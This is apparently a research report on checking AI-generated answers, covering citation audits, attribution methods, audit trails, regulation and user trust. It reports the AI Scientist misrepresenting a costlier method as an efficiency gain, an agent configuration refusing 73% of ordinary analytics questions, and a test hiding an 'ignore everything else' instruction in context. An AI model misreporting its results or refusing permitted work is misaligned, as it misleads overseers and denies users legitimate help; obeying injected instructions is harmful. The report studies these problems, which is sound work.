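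To measure how often this happens, Jeong had another language model compare each claim with the title and abstract of its cited source. Of 4,649 real citations, 15.9% did not support the claim, 46.7% supported it in part and 37.4% supported it fully. Citation precision is therefore 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. Anyone comparing two products by their published precision needs to know which rule each vendor used.

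The result also depends on the judge. GLM-5.1 found that 15.9% of citations did not support the claim, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 10.6%. GLM-5.1 was also one of the three models under test, and it rated its own citations lowest. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the AI judge did. Their agreement with the AI verdicts was weak to moderate, scoring 0.29 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These verdicts were based on abstracts, which may omit support that appears deeper in the text. When Jeong repeated the test with the full text of 149 sources, the share without support was almost the same, at 16.1%.

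In *Cited but Not Verified*, a broader audit from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. They tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's specific facts. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the facts |
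|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column shows that a citation can lead to a relevant page without supporting the claim. In the GPT-5.4 reports, 94% of the citations led to a page on the right topic, but only about half of those pages could have supported the claim. A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages may therefore conclude that a report is well sourced when many of its citations don't support its claims.

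Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures citation support, so a true statement fails if the cited page doesn't contain it. Some failures may also come from how their software matched citations to sentences. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had none of its own. Many people cite this way, but the rule may not fit every report. Here too, the researchers used a language model to judge the facts, after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

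Letting the models search more made the citations worse. With at most two tool calls per report, the cited pages supported 79% of the claims in GPT-5.4's reports and 80% in Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures were 17% and 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer research may instead lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. A report that draws on more pages is therefore not necessarily better supported.

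Two other sets of tests from February 2026 give similar results. *DRACO* (2026) consists of 100 tasks adapted from user requests to Perplexity's research agent, with grading criteria that experts wrote for each task. Rao and colleagues report that the best system scored 65% on citation quality, which was one of the two weakest areas, along with factual accuracy. In *DREAM* (2026), two of three open-source research agents scored close to zero on citations, mainly because they rarely linked claims to specific sources. One of the two ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so a strong model does not ensure good citations if the software around it isn't designed to produce them.

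A 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, about the same share as for several models in PwC's audit. The 2023 systems wrote short answers and the newer ones write long reports, so the similar results don't rule out improvement. None of these audits covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Where citation errors begin

Low recall can mean that a system makes things up, or that it finds true information but loses track of the source. To distinguish these cases, Hirsch and colleagues gave 20 questions to each of three of the highest-ranked open-source research agents and compared every component's output with its input.

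They sorted the errors into four types. A component may write something that its input does not support, rely on a part of its input that had no citation, omit the citation, or cite only some of the sources that the claim needs. The last three are citation errors, and the claim itself may well be true.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported claims |
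|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent had much lower recall than AI-Q, but most of its errors were in keeping track of sources. Its reports sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes, which readers cannot use to find a source. Such errors would mostly leave a user unable to check the claims. TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, often made the more dangerous error of attaching a precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

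The method probably assigns too many errors to the orchestrator, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the note-writing component invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. A language model classified the errors, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences.

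The results for individual components are more useful to someone building such a system. In AI-Q, short extracts copied from a single web page were wrong or misleading only 3.8% of the time. Summaries that combined several pages had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the notes written from them in 70.8%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding one line to the instructions telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall by about the same amount. Report quality did not change noticeably. With standard errors of three to four points, the true gain in recall could be considerably smaller or larger than measured.

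Chaganti found another easy improvement, which was to give the model more of each source. He tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. The sources supported 45% of the claims that cited them when the model received the first 400 characters of each retrieved paper, and 58% when it received 1,500. Giving the model the right papers instead of whatever the search had found made no further difference to this figure. Together with PwC's experiment, this suggests that it may be better to give a model more of each source than more sources, although the two studies used very different models.

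### Did the model use the source?

Someone who reads the notice clause in Harlow's contract has good reason to believe the claim about 90 days, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more for answers that nobody checks. If the model takes the notice period from the contract, it will probably also get it right for a supplier with an unusual contract, but if it writes "90 days" because most contracts have that period, it will get the unusual contract wrong and may still cite it.

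Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked to name the capital of Germany. The model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. The citation looks exactly like one from a model that took the answer from the document. The model may even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

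In 2024, researchers tested whether Command R+ would cite a document after a phrase from the model's answer was added to it. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of another document with no useful information around it, and asked the question again. The model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had rated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for another claim.

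These percentages apply to documents that the researchers had tampered with, so they do not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. Some of the relevant documents may also have actually supported the phrase. The experiment does show that, at least in that model, matching words were often enough to produce a citation.

### Removing passages to see what changes

A more direct test is to take a source away. If the model needed the notice clause to write "90 days", that wording should become much less likely without the clause. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a general method. It works as follows for a single statement:

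1. Split everything the model received into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the sentences, each with a chance of one half, and calculate the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. Repeat this with different selections, for example 32 times.
3. Find the weights that best predict this probability from the sentences that remained.

The prediction uses a simple equation:

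log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and w₁ is that sentence's weight. The constant b accounts for what the model would write with no sentences at all. The logarithm turns a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, so the effects of different sentences can be added. A large positive weight means the sentence made the statement more likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so they use a fitting method that sets most weights to zero. This is why 32 repetitions were enough for one text with 98 sentences.

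The method finds the sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. For the wrong fee of 5% in the Harlow answer, it might point to the clause in the amendment that sets the fee at 15%. A reader would then see that the model had misread the clause. A search for supporting sources would find nothing, because no document gives a fee of 5%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the weights to catch errors. A small model, Llama-3-8B, was better at judging whether its own answer was correct when they gave it only the sentences with the highest weights instead of the whole text. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the text, such as an order to ignore everything else. The method ranked the hidden instruction as the strongest influence on the answer more than 95% of the time.

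Duplicate information makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose the contract and the renewal letter both give the notice period, and the model writes "90 days" with a probability of 90% if it has at least one of them and 10% if it has neither. Removing one document at a time changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters. Removing random combinations avoids this mistake, and an ordinary fit gives both documents the same positive weight. But the equation adds the two effects, so it predicts a 75% probability with one document, when the real figure is 90%.

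A low weight also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the source. If "90 days" stays likely without the contract, the model didn't need the contract to write it, but may still have used it. A high weight doesn't show whether the source is true or up to date. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and many extra calculations for each statement, so it is better suited to testing a system before a company adopts it than to checking every answer.

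A company without that access can do a cruder version by hand. Wallat and colleagues reason that a faithful system should change its answer, or find other evidence for it, if someone changes the relevant information in a cited document. An employee could change the notice period to 75 days in a test copy of the contract, remove other documents that mention the period, and ask the question again. If the system still answers "90 days" and cites the contract, its citations do not deserve much trust.

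### Looking inside the model

Removing passages shows what affects the answer, but not how the model comes to write a citation. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose internal calculations researchers can inspect and change. They gave the model a simple question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and a one-sentence document. The document contained the answer in one run and an unrelated fact in the other. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it contained the answer.

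They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed how likely the model was to open a citation rather than end the sentence. A score of 0 meant the copied part had no effect, and 1 meant it restored the citation completely. Parts with high scores helped produce the citation.

One of the most important signals arose at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but the model's internal state at that word differed if "Uganda" had also appeared in the document. Copying this state was enough to restore a missing citation or disrupt an existing one. The model's state at the answer itself, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model's citations depend heavily on matching names between the question and the document.

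If larger models work in a similar way, they may cite a document because it mentions Harlow Freight, whether or not it contains the claim. This could be a particular problem in a company with dozens of documents about the same supplier.

The researchers could also change how the model cited sources. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 wrong citations. On harder questions that required several documents, the same approach raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative improvement but not yet useful in practice.

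These findings come from one small model and very simple questions. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how far answering and citing are separate processes. Users also cannot yet use their method to check whether a particular citation is faithful.

### What did the answer leave out?

AI systems often read more pages than they cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. Perplexity's models typically visited ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models typically visited four, but 92% of their answers had no clickable citation, and they wrote 34% without searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite nearly every page they visited.

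That last result may not be real, because the comparison relies on the companies' own search logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs listed only some of the pages the models had read. About 7% of the GPT-4o citations led to pages that were not in the logs.

The study is mainly about fairness to publishers, who get no credit or visitors when a system uses their pages without citing them. Readers do not necessarily lose anything when a page goes uncited, since it may have repeated another page or been useless. Strauss and colleagues counted every page in the logs as relevant and did not test whether the citations were accurate. Still, a list of the pages that the system read but did not cite could help someone check an important answer, because some of them might contain contrary evidence.

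Such a list doesn't help if the system never found the document. Chaganti splits recall into two parts to show where sources get lost:

citation recall = share of the right sources that the search found × share of those that the answer cited

In the Harlow example, suppose the search found four of the five documents the contract manager would have used, missing only the side letter. The answer cited three of those four and left out the delivery records. Recall is 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5, or 60%. Better writing could recover the delivery records but not the side letter, which would require a better search.

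In Chaganti's tests, the search was the main problem. The questions came from 63 recent research papers, and the right sources were the ones those papers cited. All of them were in the collection, but the search found fewer than half, and the model cited most of what the search found. Recall stayed near 40% however much of each source the model received. The papers' reference lists are an imperfect standard, since another good researcher might have cited different work, but the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

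A company has no such reference list for most of its questions. Someone who knows the subject has to identify the documents a good answer would need. For the customer Dovewood Analytics, these would include a recorded phone call, because its service credit depended on a promise made in that call. This work takes time, but a company could do it for a few dozen typical questions and use them to test each new version of its system.

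### From the public web to company files

The audits above mostly cover web pages and scientific papers rather than contracts, accounts or internal policies. Some of the problems should be smaller inside a company, where links decay more slowly, the collection is limited, and the software can block invented citations. Chaganti's experiment is the closest to this situation, because the model could cite only from a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, but the sources supported no more than 58% of the claims that cited them. A larger model would probably do better, but a closed collection clearly doesn't ensure that sources support the claims that cite them.

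Company files may cause worse problems because they contain drafts, expired versions and amendments that override earlier documents, often under nearly identical names. A citation to an old version of a contract can pass the tests for existence, support and faithfulness and still lead to a wrong decision. Only the test for omissions would reveal that a newer version exists.

The format of the citation also matters. A manager can check a link to the exact words in seconds, but has to search for the right clause if the link only opens a 60-page contract. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic already offers developers a feature that returns the position of the relevant passage in the source document. If the clause appeared next to the claim, the manager in the Harlow example would see that the two figures, 15% and 5%, don't match.

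## What must be recorded so that someone else can audit the answer?

A user can check an answer against the company's data and documents on the day they receive it. An auditor may have to check it a year later, when the data have changed, the company has replaced the AI model and the user has left. The auditor then depends on the trace, the stored record of one run from the question to the final answer.

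### What a usable trace holds

Suppose a manager asks in April for the North region's revenue, gets an incorrect figure, 250,000, and puts it in a board report. In October, an auditor wants to know where the figure came from.

| Item in the trace | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, with any earlier messages | An earlier message may have narrowed what "revenue" meant |
| Model version, settings and the company's instructions to the model | A change to any of these can change the answer |
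| Data and documents as they stood | Later corrections can hide an error or make a correct answer look wrong |
| Tool calls, in order | They show which tables and files the system opened, and which it never opened |
| The text of every query | It shows the choice of table, filters and calculation |
| The result of every query | The auditor can compare it with the sentence the manager read |
| Errors and retries | After a failed query, the system may have switched to a less suitable table |
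| The final answer | The manager may have copied only part of it and left out a warning |
| What the reviewer did | It shows who approved the figure, what they opened and what they changed |

An auditor can find the mistake in North's revenue from the query text alone, because the query doesn't limit the results to completed orders. Other errors can only be found from other records. For Dovewood Analytics' service credit, the query and result would have looked correct, but the list of tool calls would show that the agent never opened the recorded phone call.

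Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, recorded most of these items when they tested an agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for home services. They also recorded how long each run took and how many rounds of tool use it needed. Their list does not include a copy of the data or a reviewer's actions, which matter more once people act on the answers.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that organisations with formally compliant controls frequently cannot reconstruct a failed decision. He compares different kinds of system by analysis, not experiment, and concludes that a program with fixed rules can supply all the evidence an auditor needs, whereas AI agents scatter the evidence and make responsibility unclear. For example, if one agent searches the files, another runs the queries and a third writes the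 answer, each may keep its own log. The auditor may be unable to match the three logs unless they all carry the same run number.

### Why not ask the question again?

Suppose the auditor asks the system for North's revenue again in October and the answer is now 200,000. The current model may exclude cancelled orders, or a clerk may have deleted the cancelled order since April. The new answer doesn't show why the figure changed, or that the system ever gave 250,000.

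If the company saved April's query, the auditor can repeat the old calculation by running it on the current table. Asking the question again wouldn't do this, because the model would choose the table, filters and measure afresh. If the saved query returns 250,000, that would mean the cancelled order is still in the table and the system now writes a different query. A result of 200,000 would mean the data have changed.

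Those choices can differ even with the same data and model, because a language model usually selects among likely continuations partly at random. Many systems have a setting that reduces this randomness, but suppliers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that a US bank regulator now recognises that testing such a system once may not be enough.

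Before a company lets anyone rely on a system's answers, it can still use repeated runs to measure how much they vary.

### 300 runs at Thumbtack

Kolli and colleagues at Thumbtack did this with the company's own agent, which looks up which tables exist in the database, writes and runs queries, and puts the results into words. They used 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas, and asked each one three times in each of two configurations, which produced 300 traces. Every run started in a fresh session, and the order of the questions was random.

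The two configurations had the same tools and instructions but different model set-ups, which the paper labels Fast and Reasoning without naming the models.

| Measure | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in an early refusal | 73% | 0% |
| Runs that answered with real company data | 21% | 73% |
| Average time per run | 41 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Runs that reached the limit on tool use | 0% | 16% |
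| Runs with an implausible number | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Runs in which the answer contradicted the query result | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Questions with stable results over three runs | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Fast had fewer implausible numbers partly because it gave fewer numbers. It refused so often that it failed the check Kolli and colleagues use to screen out technically faulty runs. Their rule is that a batch that fails this check shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about quality, so the comparison between Fast and Reasoning is weak. Reasoning passed the check, so its results are more informative.

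For the ten finance questions, experts had written down what a good answer required, such as the table to use, the period to cover, how to break down the result and the claims to avoid. A second analyst approved each reference answer.

One question was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In one run, Reasoning chose a plausible revenue table and gave totals within about 0.3% of the reference, with similar monthly trends. But it had not used the prescribed table or broken revenue down into the number of projects and the revenue per project.

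The breakdown matters because the same growth can have very different causes. Suppose revenue rises from 100,000 to 105,000. The company may have gone from 100 projects at 1,000 each to 105 at the same price, or to 84 at 1,250 each. In the second case it has lost 16% of its projects, and a manager who sees only the total would not know.

A manager who wanted only a rough total might reasonably accept an error of 0.3%. Using the wrong table is still risky. Two tables that nearly agree this quarter may differ more next quarter, for instance if only one includes a new product, and the manager couldn't detect the larger error from the final answer alone.

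This case was not unusual. In the 30 finance runs with Reasoning, the agent used the wrong source in 15 and skipped the expected breakdown in 27. Someone grading only the final answers would have seen 30 complete and plausible replies. The traces showed which tables the agent had used, but Kolli and colleagues could call a table wrong only because an expert had written down the right one. An auditor needs both the trace and a standard like this to check it against, and a company's semantic layer can supply much of that standard.

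The agent's choices also varied from run to run. On 41 of the 50 questions, Reasoning changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the question between runs. On eight others, its interpretation stayed the same but the values changed. Two tables can lead to the same correct number, so a change on one of the 41 questions did not necessarily produce a wrong answer. But two managers who asked the same question on the same day could easily have received answers based on different data, and neither could have known this from the answer alone.

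Three runs per question measure this variation only roughly, and a fourth might have revealed more. The study also covered only one company's agent and did not test a semantic layer. Pan and colleagues' tests of AgentOnto suggest that enforcing definitions would prevent many of the wrong choices, but Kolli and colleagues have not yet tested this at Thumbtack.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

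The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has a general model called PROV for recording where something came from. PROV has three basic elements. Entities are things such as tables, documents, queries and figures. Activities are processes that use or produce entities. Agents are the people, organisations or programs, including AI agents, that are responsible for the activities.

In April's run, the query activity used two entities (the order table and the query text) and produced a third (the figure 250,000). The writing activity then used that figure to produce the sentence the manager read. The AI system was the agent responsible for both activities and acted on the manager's behalf. An auditor can follow these links back from the sentence to the order table, or start with a faulty table and find every report that used it.

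In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that such a record is not enough to audit the long reports that research agents write. Suppose an agent runs twelve queries and then writes that North's revenue rose by 4%, mainly because of new customers. A log of its actions contains all twelve queries, but the auditor still has to work out which of them, if any, supports the claim about new customers.

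Rasheed and colleagues therefore propose recording sources, reasoning steps and claims separately and labelling the links between them. A link can mark a source as supporting or contradicting a claim, for example, and each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1. If none of the twelve queries supported the claim about new customers, the auditor would see at once that the claim had no link to any source.

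They also propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that an auditor can follow all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough, which is much like citation precision.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
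- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts between sources that the system retrieved. In the Harlow Freight example, the search never found the side letter that waives the cancellation fee, so the letter's conflict with the amendment would not lower the score.

The paper's main case is the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one test, its goal was to make training a neural network more efficient without reducing the network's accuracy. The new method made the network more accurate but needed 23% more calculations and 18% more time. The AI Scientist's paper still presented this as an improvement in efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs to work out what had gone wrong.

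The logs contained the evidence against the claim, so the evaluators could find the mistake without a better record. Links between claims and evidence would mainly have saved them time. That still matters to a company with thousands of answers to audit, because few people will do a check that takes hours. Rasheed and colleagues call a system auditable only if verifying its claims takes far less effort than producing them. They argue for this position and illustrate their measures with an invented example, but they did not test whether auditors work faster with these links.

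If the model creates the links between claims and sources, a person or a separate program has to check them, because the model may link a claim to a source that doesn't support it, as it often does with citations.

### What the rules required in late 2026

Lawmakers, bank regulators and auditing boards have rules or guidance on records, but in early December 2026 most either did not yet apply to AI-generated business answers or left the details to the company.

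Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess consumers' creditworthiness. A system used to answer a question about North's revenue would normally fall outside the rule.

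The rule does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The obligations were delayed partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards meant to turn the law's general requirements into concrete procedures.

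Once the rules apply, companies that make or use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for accounting purposes, because an auditor who examines a year's accounts the following spring could find that the company had already deleted the logs from the start of that year.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance to US banks on statistical models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance recommends adequate documentation in two sentences, but it is not enforceable and explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents. It says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for those systems. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, so adding up North's orders would fall outside the guidance even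 without AI.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a guide to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. One of its sixteen components is documentation and auditability (OCC, 2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the guide mentions keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, but creates no new requirements. It also advises banks to secure audit rights and help with investigations in their contracts with AI suppliers. Without such terms, the supplier may hold most of the trace and have no duty to hand it over.

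Supervisors may be asking for more than is in the written guidance. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that US regulators were asking banks whether the banks could clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents. The report relied on two unnamed people, and the regulators declined to comment.

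Standards for audit evidence bind the auditor, not the company, but they affect which records the auditor will request. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the US. Its standard on evidence has a new paragraph about electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to its auditor (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must also test the information. Using an AI system to extract figures from suppliers' invoices would presumably count as processing. The paragraph applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so many auditors will first use it on the 2026 accounts.

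The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, is still revising its rules on audit evidence. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed a new definition of audit evidence for the digital environment and stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. It decided against rules for specific technologies because such rules would soon go out of date. The public can comment until 15 December 2026. The board's work plan, updated in March (IAASB, 2026), schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

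### Internal computation, cost and privacy

Even a complete log records only the model's inputs and outputs, not the calculations in between. Any reasons in the log, like the reasoning steps in Rasheed and colleagues' graphs, are text that the model wrote and may not describe how it reached its answer.

This matters little for North's revenue, since an auditor can see that the query is wrong without knowing why the model wrote it. It matters more for a recommendation, because no query shows how the system weighed one problem against another. An auditor can test which inputs affected the advice by removing some and asking again, but only if the company stored the inputs.

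Storing questions and queries costs little, but keeping a copy of large tables from each run can be expensive. Some databases keep earlier versions of their tables for a limited time, so a trace can record the time of a query instead of copying the data. The audit then has to take place before the database deletes the old version.

Staff time may cost more than storage. A data scientist took a few hours to write each of Thumbtack's finance reference answers and get it reviewed. At three hours each, answers for all 50 questions would take 150 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Someone would also have to update them whenever a definition changed.

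Rasheed and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that structured records save more work than they create. The studies they cite found that such records helped agents complete tasks more cheaply or more accurately. This suggests that a company could use the same records to help agents and to audit them, but it does not show that audits become cheaper.

A detailed trace also creates another copy of sensitive information. If a manager asks about salaries, the log may contain every employee's pay, and the engineers who maintain it may have no right to see that data. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026; "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI) notes that a bank's data controls may need to cover prompts, outputs and logs as well as the original data. It also lists privacy questions, including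 how little data a bank can collect, how long to keep it and when to delete it.

An auditor would like the company to keep everything for years, while a customer may have a right to have personal data deleted. The company can reduce this conflict by restricting access to its traces and storing customer numbers instead of names. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that a surviving copy matches the document the system read, but cannot use it to recover the document if the company has deleted every copy.

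## What makes users trust an answer, and do they check it?

A link or stored trace can expose a wrong answer only if somebody opens it. In surveys, many people say they use AI output without checking it. In experiments, participants left most sources unopened, and citations raised their trust even when the links were random or broken. In records of real conversations, users question more than a quarter of the replies they engage with, but these records don't capture what users do outside the chat.

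### What people say

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Of the more than 32,000 workers surveyed, 58% intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

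The first two figures need not conflict, because people can rely on a system they do not much trust, as Lee and See's account allows. The figures may also describe different groups, since only people who use AI can rely on its output. The 66% is a share of people. Someone who once pasted an unchecked figure into an email may count the same as someone who never checks anything, so the survey does not show what share of AI-generated answers goes unchecked.

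CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a smaller poll in which 35% of more than 1,000 employed Americans said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. The poll came from Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, so it is weaker evidence than the university survey. The two results are compatible, because a worker who usually checks may still have used some answers without checking them.

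Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which half of Americans, and 48% of daily AI users, described themselves as worried about AI. People were fairly comfortable with AI having a role in decisions as long as it did not make the final one. But a worker who forwards an AI recommendation without reading it critically has let the system make the final decision, even if they say they don't want AI to do that.

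### Do citations raise trust?

Experiments can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the website cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either search results that matched the answer or random links from other participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 after reading it.

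People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though citations that matched the answer raised trust further. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. A company that adds more citations may therefore gain little trust, even if the extra links help the people who use them.

Participants rarely checked citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and Ding and colleagues counted it as checked if the user moved the mouse over it, which revealed the web address. By this generous standard, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Checked answers got lower trust ratings, which could mean that doubtful people check more, that checking creates doubt, or both. Checked answers with random citations got an average trust rating of 7.55, about the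 same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Random citations seem to stop raising trust once someone looks at them, though only a small number of answers support this comparison.

In a much larger experiment, references raised people's trust in an AI answer and their willingness to share it with a friend, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, for nine queries on public issues such as government policy to fight inflation. Some participants saw the summaries without references, while others saw them with valid references or with invalid ones, such as invented or broken links.

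The two experiments' results may differ because they used different kinds of bad link. A random link from someone else's question can look out of place from its address alone, such as a recipe site under an answer about taxes. An invented link can have a plausible title and address, so a user may have to open it to find the fault. Most citation errors that audits find in AI reports are also hard to spot, because the page is real and on the right topic but does not support the claim.

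When Li and Aral looked at the nine topics separately, references raised trust significantly for three of them: inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. All nine topics concerned public affairs, so the results may not apply to a sales figure that a manager has some means of judging.

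Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed the model's confidence in each part of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. A company that judged its design only by how much users trusted the answers would therefore remove the highlighting but keep the broken links.

### Sources and reliance

Higher trust ratings do not show what people do with an answer, which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured with 308 participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one reply from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply gave an answer either alone or with a paragraph of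 explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

In the table, a participant "accepts" Theta's answer by giving the same final answer. The last two columns, calculated from the acceptance rates, show how often participants would be correct if the system were right 50% or 80% of the time and those rates stayed the same.

| What Theta's reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions at 50% | Correct decisions at 80% |
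|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Sources alone gave the best result with a system that was right half the time. With a more accurate system, adding an explanation would be better, because users would lose more by rejecting right answers. In every row, a user of the system that is right 80% of the time would still do better by accepting every answer.

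The acceptance rates for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each one correctly, so many participants probably believed the wrong answer before they saw Theta's reply. The differences between the rows are better evidence of the effect of explanations and sources.

These sources were also better than many users can expect. Kim and colleagues found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made a reply more credible, so poor sources might have increased reliance on wrong answers.

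Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. People opened a source for 26% of the replies that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the task, 2.1 minutes against 1.1 (averaged over right and wrong replies). Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people opening them more often.

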